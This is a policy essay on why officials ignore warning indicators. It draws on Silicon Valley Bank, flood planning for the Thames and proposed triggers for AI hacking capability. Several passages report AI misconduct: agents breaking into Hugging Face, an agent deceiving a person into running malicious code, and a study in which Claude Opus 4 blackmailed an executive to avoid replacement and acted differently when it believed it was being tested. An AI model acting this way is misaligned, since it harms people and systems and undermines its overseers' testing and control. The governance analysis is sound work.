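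A procedure like this can establish when to raise the alarm, but governments also need to know whom to contact and how the other government will respond. They could agree on a first step now, such as a duty to notify a named contact within 24 hours when a developer loses control of a model and another country may be exposed. They could decide later whether to share technical details or restrict a model. Even notification would require a government to admit to its rivals that one of its companies had lost control of a model. It may be as reluctant to do this as a country that fears losing trade is to report a disease outbreak.

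## Why decision-makers pass over indicators

Officials often have information and choose not to use it, as when a government knows that one of its companies has lost control of a model and does not tell its neighbours. Their reasons are usually more ordinary than rivalry. Since the 1970s, social scientists have studied what governments do with research and statistics. The US Federal Reserve has also published an unusually detailed account of one failure, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

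### How officials use indicators

Much of the research starts from a typology by Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy evaluation. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarises it. In instrumental use, officials apply a finding directly to a decision. In conceptual use, the finding gradually changes how they think about a problem. In tactical use, they cite the finding to support or attack a proposal, and in imposed use, they apply it because a rule requires them to. Other scholars add symbolic use, in which an organisation collects information with no real intention of acting on it, sometimes to delay.

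One indicator can serve all these purposes. A minister might use it instrumentally, by restricting a model because it completed 40-hour hacking tasks. Her successor might read such figures for two years and come to see hacking as mainly an AI problem. A legislator might quote the same figures to support a bill he had already drafted.

Research seems to influence policy decisions directly only rarely. Weiss thought this took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". The National Research Council cites an estimate that American programmes whose funding depended on evidence that they worked received about $1.2 billion in 2011, less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary spending. The estimate uses a narrow definition, and officials surely used evidence elsewhere too, but it gives some idea of how rarely a finding determines a budget.

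The European research project POINT carried out 12 studies of how indicators are used, on subjects such as farming in Denmark and Slovakia and transport in Sweden, drawing on documents, interviews, questionnaires and group discussions (CORDIS, *How effective are policy indicators*). *Can indicators fill the gap between science and policy?* (Sébastien, Bauler and Lehtonen, 2014) describes two of the project's cases, the European Union's sustainable development indicators and Britain's energy indicators. Both sets failed as direct input to policy, though they did influence how people thought and argued. Better design may not solve this, because an indicator can meet all the usual criteria for a good one and still go unused (*The use, non-use and misuse of indicators in sustainability assessment and communication*, 2013).

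These studies probably miss some influence. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* explains that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of one piece of evidence because many things affect a decision, so they often measure what decision-makers think of the evidence instead. An official may also not know what changed her mind.

The clearest exceptions are formulas, such as the one that uses new population figures after each American census to set how many seats each state gets in Congress. Nobody has to be persuaded that those figures matter. A trigger is meant to impose the same kind of use on an indicator that would otherwise only inform debate. Direct use is rare, which is a reason to adopt triggers, but it also suggests that politicians seldom agree to bind themselves in this way.

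### Relevant, credible and fair

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known account of why some information gets used. It argues that information is more likely to influence action when it is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the terms. Salient information is relevant to a choice the user faces and arrives in time for it. Credible information meets the user's standards of scientific adequacy. Legitimate information comes from a process the user considers fair and unbiased.

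A serious lack of any one of these can lead people to ignore the information. Governments largely disregarded the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries questioned its fairness because so few of its scientists came from those countries.

The best evidence in the companion paper comes from comparing places with similar problems. Farmers across the American Great Plains draw on the same shrinking aquifer. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and an agricultural adviser brought farmers, state officials and scientists together to build a computer model of the aquifer. The farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what a limit on pumping would do. Federal scientists supplied the modelling, and local technicians measured the wells. In parts of Texas,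 water districts were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no close links with the scientists and lacked the information needed to convince local people that limits were worthwhile.

Cash and colleagues found a similar contrast in forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. A centre serving Pacific islands met regularly with water managers and emergency officials, and gave them forecasts detailed enough to predict rainfall on one side of an island. In southern Africa, where no organisation played this role, farmers often received forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them, and might not have been able to act on them anyway.

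*Volcano alert level systems*, which applies the same criteria to eruption warnings, reports that the 2003 article draws on more than 30 case studies. These cases are hard to use as a test. For example, Nebraska had been building its model since the 1970s, so it differed from Texas in more than its links with scientists. The reasoning can also become circular, because it is easy to decide that information lacked relevance after seeing that people ignored it.

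The three qualities can also conflict. If AI developers help design a hacking test, the test is more likely to resemble how people use their models, but outsiders may trust it less. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research work is clearly relevant to a government worried about self-improving AI, but it is weaker on credibility and fairness because the company is measuring itself.

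### Warnings without a response

Political scientists tend to be more sceptical than Cash and colleagues about what good information can achieve. In a review of the field quoted by the National Research Council, Henig concludes that political science regards data "as sources of power first and foremost". On this view, a warning helps some people and weakens others, and those it weakens will dispute it however well it is designed. Gormley, whom the Council also cites, says that officials who use scientific evidence more often use it to justify an opinion than to form one.

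People who have worked with warnings sometimes blame a lack of imagination instead. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) is an opinion article by a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It recalls the intelligence reports before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the engineers who warned that cold could damage seals on the space shuttle Challenger, and the studies predicting that a large tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant. It argues that in each case the signs were visible but nobody had combined them into a picture compelling enough to prompt action.

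All of these examples ended in disaster, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. To judge how much attention they deserved, one would also have to count similar warnings that were not followed by disaster. Lack of imagination does not explain every failure either. Forecasters described the Somali famine of 2011 in dozens of bulletins before donors provided funding.

The article proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. The council would send its assessment to one senior White House official with the authority to order more testing or convene an emergency response. Giving one person responsibility is the most useful part of the plan. But the council would have no thresholds for action, so the official could respond to each worrying assessment by waiting for the next one.

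### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. These lose market value when interest rates rise, because newer bonds pay more. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

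After the bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of it. The *Executive Summary* of that review counts 31 open supervisory findings (formal instructions to correct a problem) at the time of the failure, about three times as many as at similar banks.

Supervisors had noticed that something was wrong, but their findings did not direct attention to what would bring the bank down. Of the 31 findings in the Federal Reserve's published list, 13 concern information technology, data or cybersecurity, six concern the bank's access to cash, and only one concerns its exposure to interest rates. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 for immediate attention, which left the bank little guidance about where to start. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that supervisors were assertive enough, but about the wrong risks.

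#### Changing the measure instead of the risk

The single finding on interest rates came in November 2022, less than four months before the failure. Yet SVB had breached its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The limit applied to the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what the bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. For a rise in interest rates of Δr, the loss is roughly:

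loss ≈ Δr × (D_A × A − D_L × L)

A is the value of the assets and L is the value of the liabilities, which are mostly deposits. D_A and D_L are their durations in years, each roughly the percentage by which the value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. A bank knows the duration of its bonds quite well, but has to guess how long customers will leave their money in their accounts.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of four years and $90 billion of deposits with an assumed duration of two. If rates rise by one percentage point, it loses $4 billion on the assets and gains $1.8 billion on the deposits. The net loss of $2.2 billion is 22% of its $10 billion of equity, which breaches a limit of 15%. If the bank instead assumes that deposits have a duration of three years, the loss falls to $1.3 billion, or 13%. The bank is now within the limit, although its assets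 and deposits have not changed.

SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the new assumption poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent and rising rates usually make customers move their money sooner. Between March and July, the bank also removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, and it was soon over the limit again.

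Something similar happened with the bank's stress test for a sudden loss of deposits. At the end of August 2022, the test showed the bank about $18 billion short of the cash it would need over 30 days. A month later, it showed a 90-day shortfall of about $23 billion. In October, the bank changed two sets of assumptions, which together lowered the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why the bank made these changes. Its supervisors knew about the changes and planned to check them in 2023.

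These are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen without dishonesty, because someone whose result is over the limit has a strong reason to look for errors that make it too high and little reason to look for errors that make it too low. People measuring AI face the same temptation when a company chooses how to count its research compute, or when its assessors feel pressure to find that a model is below a threshold.

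#### Why the legal triggers stayed silent

American law has automatic triggers for weak banks, but they depend on a bank's capital. SVB's main capital ratio was 12.1% at the end of 2022, above the average of about 10% for similar banks and far above the 6.5% needed to count as well capitalised. The ratio left out the fall in the value of SVB's bonds because the losses were unrealised, meaning the bank had not yet sold the bonds.

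The Federal Reserve calculates that the ratio would have been 10.4%, still well above any trigger, if SVB had counted the losses on bonds it classed as available for sale. But SVB had classed 78% of its securities as held to maturity. Accounting rules let a bank value these at what it paid, adjusted over time, on the assumption that it will never need to sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* gives this classification as one reason SVB did not stand out from other banks even after subtracting the losses on its available-for-sale bonds.

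A second legal measure, the liquidity coverage ratio, shows how much a bank's result can depend on where lawmakers set the threshold. The ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would need during a 30-day crisis. A 2019 rule change exempted SVB from the full version, which the bank would have failed in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, ending with a ratio of 83%. SVB would have passed the lighter version every month with about 102% or 103%, though that version would have applied to it only from late 2023. The Federal Reserve cautions that the bank might have managed its money differently if either version had applied.

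#### Why supervisors waited

Supervisors could act without a legal trigger. Examiners saw the breaches of the interest-rate limit in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding about them. They considered an in-depth examination of interest-rate risk for 2022, then postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to concentrate on governance and access to cash.

The bank's good ratings made this worse. Supervisors spend more time on areas with poor ratings, so a satisfactory rating for interest-rate risk made them less likely to look closely enough to change the rating. After a new team took over in 2021 and found basic weaknesses, staff wondered whether it was reasonable to downgrade a bank that had just received a satisfactory rating.

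Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The bank's reports and the supervisors' assessments both described the 30-day cash shortfall as merely "operational", but the reviewers concluded that it apparently broke a regulation and justified an order to fix it immediately.

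Other staff had identified the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that an internal report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. In mid-February 2023, a briefing to the Federal Reserve's board named SVB as a bank with significant risks. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85% of its deposits.

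These warnings were relevant, came from the institution's own experts and followed its normal procedures, so on paper they had all three qualities that Cash and colleagues consider necessary. Supervisors still did not act in time. The qualities may be necessary, but they are clearly not sufficient when several offices must agree before anyone can act and inaction is the default.

The review has its own bias, since the Federal Reserve was judging itself and partly blamed earlier decisions to loosen the rules. Its account suggests that supervisors should escalate faster, the House testimony suggests that they should rank risks better, and the record supports both. A third remedy would be to also require examiners to act when measures other than capital cross set thresholds. For example, a rule could have required a full examination whenever a bank exceeded its own interest-rate limit for two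 quarters in a row. This rule would have cost little and would probably have applied to SVB well before 2022. But banks set those limits themselves, so it would also have encouraged them to choose looser ones.

### What moved AI policy in 2026

AI policy in 2026 offers a rough comparison between two kinds of evidence. Researchers published steep trends in what models could do, and then models from several companies broke out of tests and into real computer systems. The main events in the record came in this order:

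| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February | The AI Security Institute's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks falls to 4.7 months, from eight in November | Trend |
| June | The US government makes Anthropic withdraw two models, and an executive order sets up voluntary access to models before release | Government step |
| June | University of Toronto researchers show that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm | Demonstration |
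| Summer | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic agent tries to plant malicious code in open-source software | Incident |
| September | Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August | Trend |
| By October | Similar incidents at Meta and Google have also come to light | Incident |
| November | California publishes its recommendations for stronger AI rules | Government step |
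| November | METR reports that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months | Trend |
| 7 December | California legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27 | Government step |

The incidents caused little harm but were serious warnings. According to the Oman Observer article, the OpenAI agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. The Anthropic agent invented identities to trick a person into running its code. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé observe in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that the incidents fuelled debate about slowing AI development and put growing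 pressure on policymakers to respond.

The order of events contradicts the simplest version of the claim that incidents prompted governments to act where trend lines had not. The forced withdrawal in June came before the public knew about the break-ins, and officials may have been reacting to what the models could do. California's SB 53 and the European rules for the largest models were also in force by then. New York's RAISE Act, which Matias and Zhang date to 2026, began as a 2025 bill, so the incidents cannot explain why lawmakers first proposed it.

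The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the incidents changed what lawmakers proposed. AB 1 widens the definition of a reportable incident in direct response to the summer's break-ins. SB 27, introduced the same day, mainly responds to the growing use of AI to improve AI, which none of the break-ins involved. This suggests that legislators can act on trends as well as incidents.

The incidents may still have made both bills easier to introduce, but we can't tell from the timeline. The trends were becoming steeper during the same months, so a legislator who acted in December could have been responding to either. The two are also connected, because a model has to be capable before it can break into anything. The bills date from 7 December, but that was the first day of the new session, so the date doesn't help explain what prompted them. Drafts written before the summer, or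 interviews with the people who wrote them, would be much better evidence. A list of actions also leaves out the governments that saw the same incidents and did nothing.

Incidents probably carry more weight in politics than indicators because a break-in has a date, a victim and a company that has to answer questions, while nobody has to respond to a trend line on any particular day. But decision-makers who wait for incidents give most of their attention to the ones that happen to be visible. Matias and Zhang consider the Toronto worm more worrying than the break-ins because it ran on models that anyone can download, so no developer could notice and report an attack.

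### Finding out why an indicator is ignored

Better measurement solves only some of these problems. A more accurate indicator can reduce false alarms or give earlier notice, but it does not make anyone responsible for responding or make the response less painful. SVB had nearly every problem in the table below. The last column rates how well each remedy has been tested, not how sensible it sounds.

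| Problem | Visible symptom | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision attached | People quote the figure, but nobody can say what they would do if it doubled | Set a threshold and agree on the response beforehand | Fairly good: Germany's emergency brake and Bangladesh's flood payments led to fast action, though such cases are few and none involves AI |
| Signal too late | The indicator looks healthy until the harm is obvious, as SVB's capital ratio did | Add an earlier indicator, or lower the threshold to allow for delays | Moderate: credit growth gave years of warning before banking crises, but nobody has shown that early AI skills predict later harm |
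| Meaning disputed | Everyone accepts the number, but some call it a technicality | Write down in advance what each value means, with the people who will use it | Limited: case studies such as the Nebraska water model, which differ in many other ways |
| No owner | Offices forward the warning to one another and wait | Name one official and set a deadline | Limited: interviews after the Somali famine identified the problem, but did not test the remedy |
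| Acting costs the decider more than waiting | Officials keep asking for more evidence without saying how much would be enough | Make action the default, or have someone else pay for it | Fairly good for paying: many American states adopted a more sensitive unemployment trigger when federal money covered the cost. Weaker for defaults |
| Measure gamed | The figure improves just after a change in method | Publish results by the old and new methods side by side, and let an outsider approve changes | Weak: SVB shows the problem clearly, but there is no comparison with banks that used the remedy |
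| Too many false alarms | A long list of open warnings, many of them marked urgent | Rank the warnings, require a second indicator before costly action, and keep early responses cheap | Moderate: combining indicators removed many false alarms in banking data, but this does not show that officials then paid more attention |

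## Testing, checking and revising a trigger

Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly breached its limit on interest-rate risk and then changed the assumptions behind it, so the limit did little to restrain the bank. A trigger that works at first can also stop working as models, tests and staff change. To find such problems, officials can run the trigger against past data, rehearse the response, have outsiders check the measurement, record when the trigger is nearly reached or is overridden, and review the arrangement on fixed dates and after unexpected events.

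### The upkeep routine

Back-testing means applying a trigger to past data to see when it would have gone off. There are no past catastrophes to test the hacking trigger against, and most past models were far below 40 hours, but officials can still test the timing on a smaller scale. The trigger is a quarter of the 160-hour danger level, so they can check whether a trigger set at one hour would have given hospitals enough time to prepare before a model reached four hours. It probably would not have for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above the trend that officials would have relied on.

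A back-test has to use the figures that were available at the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Officials acting before the correction would have seen the higher figures. METR still publishes results from its original task set next to those from the enlarged one, which makes back-testing easier.

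A rehearsal tests the people and the paperwork. Late on a Friday, the organiser might send the testing institute an invented result of 43 hours, then time each step until the developer has a signed order and hospital managers know what to do. The exercise could include a minister who is abroad and a developer who disputes the token budget. In Bangladesh, a trial payment might have shown how many households had no working bKash account early enough to hire a second company. Each fault needs an owner and a deadline so that it is fixed before the next rehearsal.

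Outsiders can check a measurement by recalculating it from the testers' data, which would catch an arithmetic error but not a leaked task. Repeating the test catches more, and having a separate team run its own tasks catches more still. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a separate test of AI's hacking ability with ten professional security experts. It found that this ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, while AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. With the response plan's delay of five and a half months, the middle threshold would be about 82 hours using Lyptus's estimate and 71 using AISI's, before any safety margin. These results are fairly close, but both teams measure tasks in expert hours and could share any flaw in that approach. Outside checks should start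 when the trigger does, not 18 months later as under SB 27.

The log should record every result near a threshold, every override and what happened afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The log can also reveal gaming. If ten models in a row score between 35 and 40 hours and none scores between 40 and 45, developers may be tuning their models to the test, or testers may be rounding down.

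Fixed review dates matter because people otherwise have no reason to look at a trigger that never goes off. The plan should also list the unexpected events that bring a review forward, such as a model jumping two levels at once, or a serious attack by a model that testers had placed below the threshold.

### How AI measurements go out of date

A test reaches its ceiling when the best models can do nearly all of it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. METR's time-horizon range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If a hacking test gave that range, the model might be far below the government's first threshold or well past its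 second.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The experiment measured behaviour rather than skill, but a model that held back in the same way on hacking tasks could score ten hours in the laboratory and manage 50 outside it. Testers can look for this by comparing the model's scores with what it achieves in the developer's own security work.

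Better prompting, better tools or a larger token budget can raise a score without any change to the model. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it completed the sixth on every attempt too. Extra tokens used to make little difference because models got stuck, but AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A result from January may therefore understate what the same model can do in June. Testers should repeat the measurement on every leading model still in use, with the best tools then available.

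### Replacing a measure

A measure needs replacing once its uncertainty range regularly includes values tied to different responses, because officials can no longer use the result to choose between them. Work on the replacement has to start earlier, perhaps when the best models complete half of the longest tasks, because writing and timing new tasks takes months.

One candidate test for hacking ability is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage attack challenges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, used ten of these challenges, and the Beam model failed to solve most of them. According to the report, the testing software was probably not to blame. But Beam may be worse at hacking than the best models, so the government should test those models on the challenges before adopting the benchmark.

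To carry a threshold over from an old test to a new one, testers run both on the same models while both still work. Suppose models that score about 20 hours on the old test complete about 30% of the new one. The 20-hour threshold then becomes 30%, with a range that reflects how much those models vary. This works only for levels that the old test can still measure. If its longest task takes 24 hours, testers cannot tell which new score corresponds to 40 hours. Officials then have to set that threshold from a threat model or from new tasks that people have timed.

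A successor might not use hours. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects that METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. If a law defined its trigger only in hours, there would then be nothing to measure. It would be safer for the law to describe the dangerous ability and leave the choice of test to the testing institute.

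### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan shows how monitoring can change a decision decades before it is due. The Environment Agency, England's public body for flood defence, closes the steel gates of the Thames Barrier against dangerous tides. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, so the agency's limit is an average of 50 a year. As the sea rises, it would have to close the gates for ordinary high tides too, unless the river walls upstream are raised to let higher tides through safely. The original 2012 plan set a deadline of 2065 for raising the walls.

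The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, and the number of people and homes at risk. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the report of its ten-year monitoring review, sets out what each one can change. Water levels and river flows, for example, feed into the flood models, while habitat surveys affect plans to replace lost marshland. The agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. A revision can change when the agency must raise the walls, but not how high.

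In the winter of 2013–14, the barrier closed 50 times, more than twice the previous record. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* reports that London's mayor was among those who wondered whether the plan was adequate. At its five-year review, the Environment Agency attributed the closures to exceptional river flows, found no trend and left every date unchanged. Because the limit was an average, one extreme year did not require a change.

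By the ten-year review, closures still showed no statistically significant increase. But the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. The agency also had new climate projections and a higher starting estimate for ordinary spring tides. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe how the agency and the University of Southampton then simulated many possible futures, with different tides, storm surges and forecasting errors. The results helped persuade the agency to move the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The chosen option must be working by 2070, and planning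 and construction take decades.

The closure count alone would not have changed the date. Officials would have lost years of preparation if they had waited for the count to rise, so the plan relied on projections as well as what had already happened.

Setting a new date does not ensure that the walls get built. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, and outside London it has no express power to make other owners repair theirs. The plan's advisory group asked the government for a legal footing in the planning system and for long-term funding, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. The dates may still be too late. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, relays a Financial Times report that senior agency officials think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, and that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If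 50 is an average, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due.

### Who may move a threshold

The Thames plan separates the danger level from the date it is expected to be reached, and a government can divide authority over an AI trigger similarly. The testing institute would decide how to measure hacking ability and estimate the doubling time. How much danger to accept is a political choice, so only the minister should be able to change the 160-hour danger level, with parliament's approval. The trigger would then be calculated with the lead-time formula. Developers could submit evidence but would not take part in the decisions.

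Officials should not raise a threshold while they are testing a model that is close to it. They may sometimes need to lower a threshold quickly, but such an emergency change should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless parliament confirms it, because a government could also use this power against a company it dislikes.

People sometimes revise a threshold because they have learned something, and sometimes because crossing it has become inconvenient. The timing of the revision is one sign of which reason applies. The Environment Agency moved its deadline at a scheduled review, long before closures approached the limit, whereas Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumption about deposits while it was in breach.

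Published reasons are another sign, if outsiders can check them and they would apply whatever the result was. The Environment Agency cited improved climate models. The same evidence suggested that the first deadline downstream of the barrier might be able to move later, which makes it less likely that the agency was looking for reasons to hurry, although that deadline stayed at 2040. The bank's new assumption, by contrast, had little support.

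Outside approval is the hardest sign to fake. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, reviewed the Environment Agency's work on sea level and river flows, and the agency consulted the public and an advisory group before updating the plan (Environment Agency, 2023). Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped a research threshold that it was struggling to show its models had not reached, but it did not need outside approval.

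None of these signs is conclusive, because people often notice that a threshold is faulty when a model crosses it. Officials can reduce suspicion by applying the new value only to later models and keeping the current model under the old rule unless outside reviewers confirm the fault. They can also repeat the back-test with the new value. If the only change in the results is that one model no longer crosses the threshold, the revision was probably made for convenience.

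### Testing the hacking trigger

Suppose that a year after the government adopts its plan, the doubling time has fallen from four months to two. The newest models also complete every task in the hacking test, including the longest, which takes 24 hours. The test can no longer show that a model has reached 40 hours, so the middle response would never start, however dangerous the models became.

The doubling time has changed by more than a month, so the plan requires an early review. With the same delay of five and a half months, the formula now puts the middle threshold at about 24 hours. The original plan set it at 40 hours, below the formula's 62, to leave room for measurement errors. Keeping the same proportion would now put it at about 15 hours. At the old top level of 80 hours, models would be two months from the danger level, and officials might spend both months waiting for a confirmed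 result.

| Entry in the plan | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to hospitals, banks and power companies | At 20 hours | Always in force | Every leading model now exceeds 20 hours |
| Restriction to vetted security teams | At 40 hours | At 15 hours | Models improve more during the same delay |
| Ban on use outside the developer | At 80 hours | At 40 hours | This restores the four months before the danger level |
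| Test | Longest task 24 hours | Tasks of up to 200 hours, or a successor test | The old test cannot measure the top level |
| Result at the test's ceiling | No rule | Counts as 40 hours for 30 days while a second team runs longer tasks | Otherwise a test that is too easy would block the response |
| Prime minister's override | At most 60 days | At most 30 days | Models now double in 60 days |
| Measurements that end a response | Below 25 and 50 hours | Below 9 and 25 hours | They have to stay below the new thresholds |
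| Scheduled review | Every six months | Every three months | Six months now covers three doublings |

The owners, the legal powers and the three months for hospital upgrades stay the same. Although AI is improving faster, hospitals cannot install new systems any faster, so the thresholds have to change.

The new ceiling rule would immediately bar outside use of the newest models for 30 days. That is harsh if the only fault was a short test, and a good reason to build the successor test before models reach the old one's upper limit. The hospital upgrades would also start late. With 14 days for the decision and three months for the work, they would be ready in time only if the best model's true level today is below about 48 hours, which the old test cannot determine.
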